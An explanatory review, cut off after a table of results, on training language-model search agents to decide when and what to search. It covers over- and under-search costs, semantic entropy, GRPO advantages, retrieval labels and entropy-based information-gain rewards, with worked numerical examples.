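# Using a language model's own uncertainty to reward it for searching

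## What a search agent is and how its search decisions are trained

A search agent is a language model that can search and read the results while working on an answer. The search tool may return passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia or pages from the live web. Developers add the tool because a model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training text and has gaps before that date. Without the tool, a model tends to fill the gaps with plausible but false statements.

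Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an older method, runs one search on the user's question and gives the model the retrieved passages before it answers. In a search agent, the model chooses when to search and may search several times. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats search agents as the first of three stages, followed by systems that write long research reports and systems that propose and test hypotheses.

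Developers have to train the model to decide well when to search. They can mark the points in a piece of work where a search belongs and train the model to imitate those marks. They can also compute a reward, without any marking, from the model's own output probabilities before and after a search. These probabilities take little extra computation because the model produces them anyway, but it is harder to determine how far they can be trusted as a guide to searching.

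### One run of a search agent

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced an agent that many later studies use as their starting point or baseline. The model's instructions are to reason first, write a query between two tags if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and put its final answer between another pair of tags. When the model finishes a query, a program pauses it, runs the search, adds the top three passages to the text and lets the model continue. The run ends when the model writes an answer or reaches its limit on actions.

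*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of finding which country the football club Sul América Esporte Clube plays in. One of the paper's trained models sent the question to the search tool almost word for word, read the passages and answered "Brazil". Another, trained with a different reward, gave no definite answer. Finding out where the club's founder was born would probably take two searches, and the wording of the second query would depend on the results of the first.

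During a run, a search agent decides whether to search, what to ask, and when to stop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division between control over searching, the wording of queries, and the use of results. Whether to search and when to stop have the same form. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a choice between two actions, SEARCH and ANSWER, which the model makes at every turn based on the question and the search history so far. The model skips searching if it chooses ANSWER on the first turn, and stops searching if it chooses ANSWER later.

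Deciding what to ask is different from deciding whether to search, because the model must write the query as free text and may write it badly. A model can be right to search and still get nothing from a poor query. This complicates any reward that scores a search by its effect on the model's answer, since a poor query and an unneeded search can both leave the answer unchanged.

### What a wrong decision costs

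Over-search means searching for what the model could have answered correctly without searching, and under-search means answering without a search the model needed. Wu and colleagues measured both in two agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, each built on a model with seven billion parameters, using four sets of multi-hop questions, which require a chain of several facts. For every step in which an agent had searched, they asked the model the same sub-question again and let it use only its internal knowledge and the preceding text. R1-Searcher answered correctly in 20.2% of these steps and Search-R1 in 27.7%. Of the steps in which the agents had not searched, 63% of R1-Searcher's and 34% of Search-R1's contained errors. Wu and colleagues count these errors as under-search, which probably overstates it, because some wrong steps come from faulty reasoning that no search would have fixed.

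Needless searches use tokens, incur fees, delay the answer and give the model more text to process. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) combines these costs into one figure per correct response, counting each search call as 500 generated tokens. This may well understate the cost of searching, because at the prices the paper cites, $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, a call costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. When the search limit for o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, was raised from zero to nineteen, the cost per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120 tokens. Overall accuracy was 57.4% without search, 60.9% with up to three searches and 60.1% with up to nineteen.

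Xie and colleagues also took the questions that six models answered correctly and reduced the searches in each run to the smallest number that still gave the right answer. The models averaged 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%. This figure excludes unnecessary searches on questions the models got wrong.

Searching can also lead models to answer questions they should decline. Half of the questions in the same study have no answer, such as who won a tournament that has not yet taken place. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The retrieved documents seem to account for much of this drop. GPT-4o-mini declined correctly 91% of the time when all the relevant documents indicated that the question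 had no answer, but only 18% of the time when all of them appeared to support an answer. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer.

When a model skips a search it needs, it still produces a fluent answer, but without the needed fact. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter model answering directly from memory matched the reference answer on 18.1% of questions, averaged over seven benchmarks. Training the model to reason without a search tool raised this to 27.6%, and training it to reason with one raised it to 43.1%. A reward that only discouraged searching would therefore lower accuracy considerably.

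### Uncertainty as a number

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities are called its output distribution. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of this answer is −0.92 (all logarithms here and below are natural). A certain answer has a log-probability of zero, and less probable answers have more negative values. Long answers have low log-probabilities merely because they contain more tokens, so many methods divide the log-probability by the number of tokens.

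Here, a model's belief means its probability distribution over possible answers, given what it has read so far. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* and note that nobody can compute the distribution exactly, because the possible answers include every string of words. In practice, researchers estimate it from a sample of the model's answers.

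Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a belief that gives probability b(y) to each answer y, the entropy is

H = −Σ b(y) log b(y).

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one answer and highest when the probability is spread evenly, reaching 1.10 for three answers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model's answers to the football question fall into three groups, and the model then reads one of two passages.

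| What the model has read | Brazil | Portugal | Argentina | Entropy | Log-probability of "Brazil" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | −0.69 |
| The question and a helpful passage | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.39 | −0.11 |
| The question and a misleading passage | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.39 | −2.81 |

Both passages lower the entropy by 0.64, but the log-probability of the correct answer rises by 0.59 after the helpful passage and falls by 2.12 after the misleading one. Entropy depends only on how concentrated the belief is, not on which answer it favors. The last column does show the difference, but calculating it requires already knowing that the answer is Brazil.

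Strictly speaking, information gain is the fall in entropy after an observation. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and other papers instead use the term for the rise in the log-probability of the known answer.

### Semantic entropy

The table treats "Brazil" as a single answer. A real model might write "Brazil", "It plays in Brazil" or "The club is Brazilian", and an entropy computed over exact wordings would count these as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to fix this, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a test for unreliable answers. The calculation has three steps.

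1. Sample several answers to the same question from the same model, varying only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues took ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement. "Paris" does not entail "The capital of France is Paris" when it stands alone, but it does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"
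3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and take the entropy over the groups.

When the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can be used as that group's probability. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls this version cluster-assignment entropy. For example, suppose the football question gets ten differently worded answers, of which five mean Brazil, three Portugal and two Argentina. Their entropy is 2.30 when each answer is counted separately, but 1.03 when they are grouped by meaning, which is the value in the first row of the table.

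Grouping answers by meaning makes entropy better at detecting errors. Farquhar and colleagues tested how often each measure would assign more confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. The grouping can go wrong. In one of their examples, the model gave a launch date sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the method put these into separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. A more serious limit is that semantic entropy only measures how much the meaning of an answer varies from sample to sample, so it is low when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

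### Rewards, groups and advantages

Developers have three main ways to shape how an agent searches. They can write instructions in the prompt, fine-tune the model on examples of good runs, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a reward determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next action.

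The simplest reward is an outcome reward, given once for the correctness of the final answer. Jin and colleagues used an outcome reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. A step reward scores part of the run, such as a single search.

To turn rewards into changes in the model, many of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. The policy makes several attempts at the same question. GRPO then compares each attempt with the others by computing its advantage:

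advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those of attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. Retrieved passages stay out of the calculation, since the model did not write them. This detail matters more than one might expect: when Jin and colleagues let the retrieved text back in, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. (They ran that comparison with PPO, an older method that estimates advantages with a second, trained network.)

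Consider four attempts at one question under an outcome reward. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Attempt | What the model did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answered correctly from memory | 1 | +1 |
| B | Searched three times and answered correctly | 1 | +1 |
| C | Answered wrongly from memory | 0 | −1 |
| D | Ran one good search, then misread the result | 0 | −1 |

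Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. Attempt B receives as much reward as attempt A, even if its three searches added nothing. The good query in attempt D receives the same penalty as the misreading that followed it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a lack of fine-grained credit assignment, and the problem gets worse as runs grow longer.

Now suppose all four attempts are correct. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and each reward minus the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and all four advantages are zero. The advantages are also zero when all four attempts fail. In either case, the model learns nothing from the rewards for that question. *RePO* (2025) links this problem to tasks that are much too easy or too hard and to policies whose attempts have become too similar.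 Wang and colleagues, who call it advantage collapse, found it in a substantial part of their training iterations, particularly with smaller models. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Lin and colleagues describe, filters out questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails and samples more to replace them.

Groups close to these extremes have the opposite effect. If only attempt A had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each of the others would have had −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

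When a model answers a question correctly on every attempt, an outcome reward does not discourage needless searches. Such searches are probably common on these questions, because the model could likely have answered many of them from memory.

Step rewards can break such ties, because two attempts with the same ending may differ along the way. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which each token receives the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so an early step also gets credit for later ones. Wang and colleagues object that using an outside model to score the steps is expensive and may introduce biases, and that estimating a step's value by replaying the rest of the run gives noisy results unless there are many replays. Using the model's own probabilities requires neither an outside judge nor replays, which explains much of their appeal.

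### What "no retrieval labels" means

Papers in this area often describe their methods as needing no annotation, which may refer to retrieval labels, answer labels or both. A retrieval label marks whether the model should search at a given point, or which search is right there. It may come from a person, another model or an automatic procedure. An answer label is the known correct answer to a training question, and it contains no information about when to search. Some training signals use neither kind of label.

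Answer labels are much easier to get than retrieval labels, because public question-answering datasets contain many of them. They also stay valid whichever model is being trained, while a retrieval label can go out of date because a search that one model needs may be unnecessary for a model that has learned more.

Methods that need no retrieval labels can still need answer labels. Hu and colleagues accurately describe their system, InfoReasoner, as working "without manual retrieval annotations", but its reward measures the rise in probability of the known correct answer. Wang and colleagues call their step rewards "intrinsic" because they derive them from the policy's own probabilities, but those are probabilities of the reference answer. Qi and colleagues ask the model whether it can answer yet, then multiply the resulting reward by the correctness of the final answer, so a wrong answer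 gets no reward. All three methods need an answer label for every training question. A reward computed purely from the fall in entropy needs none, and could in principle be used on questions that have no written answer.

Researchers have proposed four ways to train a model's decision to search. The first trains the model to imitate retrieval labels, which mark where a search belongs. The second rewards a fall in the model's entropy over answers after a search, and needs neither retrieval labels nor known correct answers. The third rewards a rise in the probability of the known correct answer. The fourth keeps the reward for a correct final answer and adds a test of whether the model needed to search to reach it.

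## Teaching the decision with retrieval labels

Retrieval labels specify the wanted behaviour directly, so the model can learn to imitate them as it learns to continue any other text, without a reward. Developers can also read the labels, so if a trained model searches too often, they can look for the examples that taught it to do so and correct them. With a reward computed from the model's probabilities, they can inspect only a number for each search.

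Labels are most valuable for questions on which the model is confident. Suppose a country elected a new leader after the model's training data was collected. The model gives the old leader's name in every sample, so its entropy is close to zero and its probabilities give no sign that it should search. A person labelling the question would mark it for search because the office changes hands. A model also needs to search when a user wants a citation, even if it already knows the fact. Labels can teach a model to search in such cases if the labellers take these reasons into account.

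### Recording how people search

The most direct way to make labels is to record people at work. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built a text-based web browser for this purpose. At each step, the user could send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage, or stop and write the answer. People used a graphical version that recorded their commands. The researchers then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to read a written summary of each situation and produce the command the person had chosen.

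The 56 contractors, most of whom had a university degree, recorded 6,209 demonstrations. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes, so they took roughly 1,550 hours in total. The contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, which the researchers used to train a second model to score answers. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Graders preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

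The comparisons contributed much of this result. Graders preferred the best of 64 answers 68% of the time over a single answer from the model trained only on demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by only about 0.13, which on the paper's scale means that graders would prefer the new model's answer about 53% of the time. Another doubling would have required 1,550 more hours.

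WebGPT's demonstrations also contain little about whether to search at all. The model could answer only after quoting at least one passage, so every answered question involved browsing. It could learn what to look for and when to stop, but not when it could answer from memory alone.

### Asking a stronger model

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) included the option of not searching and replaced most of the human work with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It added special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One set of tokens marks whether to retrieve passages, continue without them, or keep using those already retrieved. Others record whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence the model has just written, and how useful the whole response is. Because these tokens are part of the text, the model decides whether to search by ordinary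 next-token prediction.

1. GPT-4 judged whether outside documents would help to produce a better response, which gave about 12,600 labels for the retrieval decision. It also produced labels for the other tokens.
2. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model, the critic, to reproduce these judgements. On examples held back from its training, it matched GPT-4's retrieval decision 93.8% of the time.
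3. The critic inserted the special tokens into 145,619 training examples, and a search tool supplied passages wherever the critic called for them.
4. The final model learned from these examples to write both the text and the tokens, and no longer needed the critic.

The final *Self-RAG* model learned by imitation alone. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) still uses it as a baseline but mistakenly describes the model's training as partly reinforcement learning.

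The seven-billion-parameter version answered 54.9% of questions about little-known subjects correctly, compared with 48.7% for a baseline. The baseline was the same base model, trained on the same examples without the special tokens or passages, then given retrieved passages at test time. On a task that required long answers with citations, citation precision, which measures how often the cited passages fully support the model's claims, was 66.9%, compared with 5.0% for the baseline. These gains come from the whole method, including the model's training in reading and grading passages, so they do not isolate the value of the retrieval labels.

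The labels gave developers a useful control. The model searches when

P(retrieve) / (P(retrieve) + P(do not retrieve)) > δ,

where δ is a threshold that developers can change without further training. Asai and colleagues set it to 0.2 for most tasks. For the task with citations they set it to zero, which in effect makes the model search every time. This weakens the argument that labels can teach a model to search for the sake of a citation, since here a fixed rule replaced the learned decision. The training did keep answers close to the evidence, however. Only 2% of the model's correct answers on two question sets were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15–20% for other models that had the same kind of access.

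GPT-4 made its judgements without information about which questions Llama 2 could answer. One of the worked examples in its instructions marks "What is the capital of France?" as needing retrieval, on the grounds that documents "can still help" with a widely known fact. That label is reasonable if the user wants a source, but it teaches over-search if the user only wants the answer, because Llama 2 can almost certainly give it without retrieval.

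To check GPT-4's retrieval decisions, Asai and colleagues judged 20 of them using the same instructions and agreed with 19 (95%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Because both followed the same instructions, the check could not reveal a fault in the instructions themselves. Nakano and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time about which of two answers was better. Neither figure measures how often two people agree on whether a particular search is needed.

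### Trying each strategy

Another way to label a question is to let the model attempt it with and without searching. In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) ran three strategies on each question: answering from memory, searching once, and searching repeatedly while reasoning. They labeled the question with the simplest strategy that gave the correct answer. For example, if a model could say from memory that Sul América Esporte Clube plays in Brazil, the question would get the label "no search" even if both kinds of search also gave the right answer.

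This method requires known answers, but nobody has to judge how much searching a question needs. It produces no label when all three strategies fail, so the researchers labelled those questions "one search" if they came from a dataset of single-fact questions and "several searches" if they came from a multi-hop dataset. They ran the strategies on 400 questions from each of six datasets and trained a separate classifier with 770 million parameters to predict the label from the question alone. The model that answered the questions did not change.

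With GPT-3.5 as the answering model, Adaptive-RAG answered 49.0% of test questions correctly and used an average of 1.03 searches. Searching repeatedly on every question gave 49.7% with 2.81 searches, and searching exactly once gave 45.3%. The classifier therefore saved many searches with little loss of accuracy, but it often missed questions that needed no search. In a test with a smaller answering model, it correctly identified only 30.5% of the questions labelled "no search", and sent about 47% of them to a single search and 22% to repeated searching.

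Perfect labels would help considerably more. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1, a newer model with eight billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of the same six datasets. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Strategy | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 32.8% | 0 |
| Always search once | 38.4% | 1.00 |
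| Adaptive-RAG | 40.3% | 1.85 |
| Ideal decisions about whether to search | 47.1% | 0.67 |

On each dataset, the ideal system's search rate equals the share of questions that the model answered wrongly from memory. Adaptive-RAG would assign its labels the same way if every question received one. The ideal system gains accuracy partly by avoiding searches that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. On one trivia dataset, always searching gave 61.0% accuracy, never searching gave 63.6%, and ideal decisions gave 73.6%.

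Even these ideal "search" labels mark the questions that the model could not answer from memory, whether or not a search would have found the answer. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, the ideal system searched for 55% of the questions, yet it still answered 39% of all the questions wrong. Memory and search therefore both failed for most of the questions it searched.

### Writing reference queries

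Labels can also cover what to search for. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-hop questions already divided into sub-questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o refined the sub-questions and their answers and wrote several search queries for each sub-question. The researchers sent these queries to several search sources, such as Google, Bing and a stored copy of Wikipedia, and kept those that returned valid results from at least half the sources. This left 60,000 reference queries, and the researchers trained on about 19,000 examples.

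In *StepSearch* the labels enter through rewards, and the model does not imitate them directly. At the end of a run, the model receives a reward for the correctness of its answer and a bonus for queries that share words with the reference queries. Each search also has its own reward:

step reward = average gain in coverage of the reference documents − share of retrieved documents seen before.

The reference documents are those that contain the answers to the sub-questions. A program measures coverage by comparing the words in the reference documents with those in the retrieved documents, giving more weight to rare words. Wang, Zheng and colleagues call the gain in coverage "information gain", but they calculate it without using the model's probabilities.

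Suppose a question has two reference documents, and earlier searches reached a similarity of 0.2 to the first and 0.6 to the second. A new search returns three documents, whose best similarities to them are 0.7 and 0.5, respectively. The gains are 0.5 and zero, which average 0.25. If one of the three documents had already appeared in an earlier search, the penalty would be 0.33 and the step reward would be −0.08, even though the new search found most of a missing document.

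The step rewards and query bonus together raised accuracy, especially for the smaller model. A three-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer on an average of 29.4% of questions across four multi-hop benchmarks, compared with 17.9% when it was trained with the same basic method but rewarded only for its answer. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the average was 36.2%, compared with 32.2% with the answer reward alone.

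The queries written by GPT-4o contributed little to the larger model's result. Without the bonus for matching them, the model's average fell only from 36.2% to 35.7%, and its score on the HotpotQA benchmark rose from 38.0% to 40.4%. This is probably because many different queries can find the same page, so a good query may share few words with GPT-4o's. Without the step rewards, the average fell to 32.4%. When the researchers used the query bonus without the step rewards, the model could also start producing incoherent output during training.

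Like WebGPT, StepSearch requires at least one search in every run, and it gives no reward for an answer produced without searching. It therefore teaches the model how to search but cannot teach it when to answer from memory.

When *StepSearch* appeared in May 2025, researchers were already moving from imitating labels to reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, as in Search-R1. Shi and colleagues describe the same change in how models learn to break a question into queries. Early systems relied on prompts or manually annotated data, which often fitted the final task poorly, and later ones rewarded queries that led to a correct answer. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) went further and derived a reward for each search from the model's own probabilities. Liang, Ma and colleagues say an advantage over StepSearch is that their method needs only questions and answers.

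### Why a correct label can become wrong

The following invented example shows how the correct label for a question changes with what the model knows.

| Question | Small model before training | Large model | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | No search | No search | No search |
| Which country does Sul América Esporte Clube play in? | Search | No search | No search |
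| Who won the club's latest match? | Search | Search | Search |

If the two models swapped labels, the large model would learn to look up the club's country, which it already knows, and the small one would learn to guess. The last column shows how a label can become outdated. If the small model learns during training that the club is Brazilian, perhaps because it has read the same passage many times, the old label still rewards a search the model no longer needs.

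*Adaptive-RAG* gives an idea of the size of this effect. Without searching, its three answering models got 16.0%, 19.3% and 44.3% of the same test questions right. Under Jeong and colleagues' labelling rule, these are also the shares of questions that should be labelled "no search". If developers trained the strongest model on labels made with the weakest, at least 28% of the questions would be wrongly labelled as needing a search.

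Training can also change the labels for a single model. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, training a model to reason without a search tool raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points over answering directly, so at least 9.5% of the questions would change from "search" to "no search". Some of this gain comes from letting the model reason before answering, so it is an imperfect measure of what the model learned in training.

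Whether a model needs to search does depend partly on the question. No model can know yesterday's result from its training text, and most models know little about obscure people. Marina and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on features such as the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and places in a question, without consulting the model at the time of the decision. On every dataset, at least one group of features matched the accuracy of methods based on the model's uncertainty. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the classifiers made few fine distinctions between questions. On HotpotQA they triggered a search on 88–100% of the questions, and on the trivia dataset all but one of them triggered a search on less than a third. They seem to have learned mainly how often searching helps on each dataset.

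In a human demonstration, the labels for later steps also depend on the pages the demonstrator opened. If the model writes a different query and reads different pages, the next recorded action may not suit its situation, even if the model's knowledge matches the demonstrator's.

### Making new labels during training

Supporters of labels can reply that Adaptive-RAG's procedure is automatic, so developers could rerun it regularly with the current model and replace any label that has changed. This would remove most of the mismatch between models and much of the staleness, and it would work for any question with a known answer.

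The new labels would require extra computation. A single attempt per question is unreliable, because if the model answers a question correctly half the time, its label of "search" or "no search" would be largely random. With ten attempts per question, a training set of 170,000 questions, the size used for Search-R1, would require 1.7 million short answers for each round of labelling, not counting any attempts with search. Developers could reduce this by relabelling only the questions in the next batch, which would make the procedure similar to the reward methods that test the current model's need for search during training.

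Automatic labels also lose the main advantage of human ones. The procedure assigns "no search" whenever the model's answer from memory matches the reference answer, even if the user needs a source or both answers are out of date. Human labellers can avoid these mistakes only if they are instructed to. For instance, graders comparing WebGPT's answers with Reddit answers were told to accept anything that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president. Labels made under such a rule would not teach a model to check for recent changes.

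Developers could combine the two kinds of label by keeping fixed labels for questions that call for current information or a citation, and regenerating the rest from the model as it learns. The fixed labels would stay valid because the reason for searching would not depend on what the model knows.

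## Rewarding a drop in the model's uncertainty

Relabelling keeps retrieval labels up to date as the model changes, but it works only for questions with known answers. An entropy reward equals the fall in the model's entropy over answers after a search, so developers could also use it on questions without known answers, such as those about a company's internal documents.

The argument for this reward is that a model needs to search when it cannot settle on one answer, and a good search result should rule out most of the alternatives. Hu and colleagues describe the idea behind InfoReasoner similarly, as making the model less uncertain about the correct answer. The reward adjusts as the model learns. Once a model reliably answers that Sul América Esporte Clube plays in Brazil, its entropy is already near zero, so it gets almost no reward for looking up the club.

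### Expected information gain

The idea is older than language models. In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment's value by how much it should reduce the entropy of the experimenter's belief, averaged over its possible results. This average, now called expected information gain, is useful because people have to choose an experiment before they see its result.

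In a game of 20 Questions with eight equally likely candidates, the entropy is 2.08. A yes-or-no question that is true of four candidates leaves four whatever the reply, so the entropy falls to 1.39 and the expected gain is 0.69. A question that is true of only one candidate could end the game at once, but it usually leaves seven, so its expected gain is only 0.38. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) samples several questions from a language model playing the game, calculates the expected gain of each, and trains the model to prefer the more informative ones. This training made the model better at asking questions.

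A search agent can rarely do this calculation because it has no complete list of candidate answers and cannot predict which passages a query will return. In practice, a training program can measure how far the entropy fell only after the search.

### The theory behind InfoReasoner

Hu and colleagues start with the agent's belief b(y) about the correct answer, Y. After a search returns an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

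b_new(y) = P(o | y) b(y) / Σ P(o | y′) b(y′).

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. An answer gains probability if the observation was more likely under that answer than under the alternatives.

An uncertainty functional, U, measures the uncertainty in a belief as a single number. Hu and colleagues require U to be zero when the agent is certain, to be concave, and not to rise on average after an observation. Concave means that a mixture of two beliefs is at least as uncertain as the two beliefs are on average. Entropy meets all three conditions. If a search changes the agent's belief from b to b_new, the one-step gain is U(b) − U(b_new). The expected gain is the average of this difference over the observations the agent might receive.

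The expected gain is never negative. In the paper this follows immediately from the third condition, which nearly assumes the result. It can also be proved from Bayes' rule and concavity. Weighting each possible new belief by the probability of the observation that leads to it gives

Σ P(o) b_new(y) = Σ P(o | y) b(y) = b(y),

where both sums run over the possible observations. The new beliefs therefore average out to the old one. By concavity, their average uncertainty cannot be higher than the uncertainty of the old belief. With entropy, the expected gain is zero only when the observation has no connection with the answer.

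Gains from successive searches add up to the total fall in uncertainty. If a run passes through the beliefs b₀, b₁ and b₂, then

[U(b₀) − U(b₁)] + [U(b₁) − U(b₂)] = U(b₀) − U(b₂),

and the intermediate terms cancel in the same way over any number of searches. A model therefore cannot increase its total reward by splitting one useful search into five. A search that leaves the belief unchanged earns nothing, but it also costs nothing, so developers who want fewer searches would have to add a charge for each one.

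InfoReasoner's training algorithm does not keep this property. It compares each search with the question alone, without the results of earlier searches, and then averages the rewards over the run. If the model ran the same search twice and got the same passages, the second search would score as well as the first.

Better sources have a higher expected gain. "Better" has a strict meaning here, taken from the statistician David Blackwell: source 1 is better than source 2 if someone could produce the output of source 2 from the output of source 1 without knowing anything more about the answer. For example, a full web page is better than the same page with half its lines deleted at random. Once the agent has read the output O₁ of the better source, the output O₂ of the other adds nothing, so

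H(Y | O₁) = H(Y | O₁, O₂) ≤ H(Y | O₂),

where H(Y | O) is the expected entropy after reading O. The inequality holds because extra information cannot raise expected entropy. Few real sources can be ranked this way. Wikipedia and a newspaper archive each contain facts that the other lacks, so the result does not say which one an agent should search.

### What the proofs assume

The first and third results assume that the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Language models do not do this reliably, and a misleading passage can make them more uncertain. Hu and colleagues consider the resulting negative reward useful because it discourages searches that confuse the model.

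Even a perfect Bayesian agent sometimes becomes more uncertain after a search. Suppose it gives Brazil a probability of 0.9 and Portugal 0.1, which is an entropy of 0.33. It expects a search to confirm Brazil with probability 0.8, and otherwise to return a passage that leaves the two countries equally likely. The expected entropy after the search is 0.14, so the search is worth running. One time in five, though, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the reward is −0.37, which penalises the agent for a search that correctly showed it was too confident.

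Hu and colleagues also assume that new evidence outweighs the model's prior bias. In their account, the search tool returns evidence and the model then produces its own reading of that evidence. The reading could depend on what the model already believed, but the theory ignores this:

P(reading | evidence, belief) ≈ P(reading | evidence).

A model that strongly favours Manchester might overlook a mention of Bolton in a long passage. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this confirmation bias and describe their theoretical bounds as an upper limit on what a real model could achieve. The first result would hold without the assumption if the agent allowed for its own bias when updating, but in practice models probably don't do this.

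The proofs also depend on how expected gain is defined, as an average over the observations that the agent itself expects. If many web pages repeat the same mistake and the agent does not expect this, the proofs do not rule out that its searches could mislead it on average.

For an agent that meets all these conditions, the expected fall in entropy equals the expected rise in the log-probability of the correct answer, so developers could use either as a reward and get the same result on average. The choice matters in practice because real models don't meet all the conditions.

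### An example with twelve answers

One of Hu and colleagues' test questions asks in which city the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. The band is Buzzcocks, and the answer is Bolton. To calculate an entropy reward, the program samples twelve short answers from the question alone and twelve more with the retrieved documents included. It groups the answers by meaning and subtracts the second set's entropy from the first's. Hu and colleagues chose twelve after comparing smaller samples with a set of 64. With about twelve answers, the average error in the estimated gain was below 0.02, and larger samples reduced it only slightly.

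The counts in this table are invented.

| What the model has read | Manchester | London | Bolton | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.08 | |
| The question and good evidence | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| The question and misleading evidence | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

As in the earlier football example, the misleading search earns as much as the good one. If the two searches came from different attempts in a GRPO group, the entropy reward would not favour either. Hu and colleagues recognise that an entropy reward can reinforce confident errors, and they instead train InfoReasoner by rewarding increases in the probability of the known answer.

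The reward also does little to correct a model that starts out confidently wrong. Suppose the correct answer is Bolton, but eleven of the model's twelve answers before any search are Manchester, which gives an entropy of 0.29. The first search finds a page that mentions Bolton, and the answers split six to six. The entropy rises to 0.69, so the reward is −0.41. After a second search, eleven answers are Bolton, and the reward is +0.41. The total is zero, even though the model has switched from the wrong answer to the right one. No run that starts with these twelve answers could earn more than 0.29 in total, because entropy cannot fall below zero.

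The *Love Bites* question also shows how hard it is to value a single search. One document names the band and another says where the band was formed. Using the reward they trained on, Hu and colleagues found that the two documents together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. The first search may barely change the model's answers about the city, but the model needs the band's name to write the second query.

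### Adding entropy to a reward for correct answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether good tool calls lower entropy. They fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to use search and a Python interpreter. Another language model graded each tool call as good or bad. The researchers then compared the average entropy per token in the reasoning just before and just after each call.

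| Type of task | Qwen, good calls | Qwen, bad calls | Llama, good calls | Llama, bad calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.037 | +0.018 | −0.041 | −0.001 |
| Search | −0.014 | +0.038 | +0.001 | +0.033 |
| Deep search | −0.023 | +0.003 | −0.030 | +0.002 |

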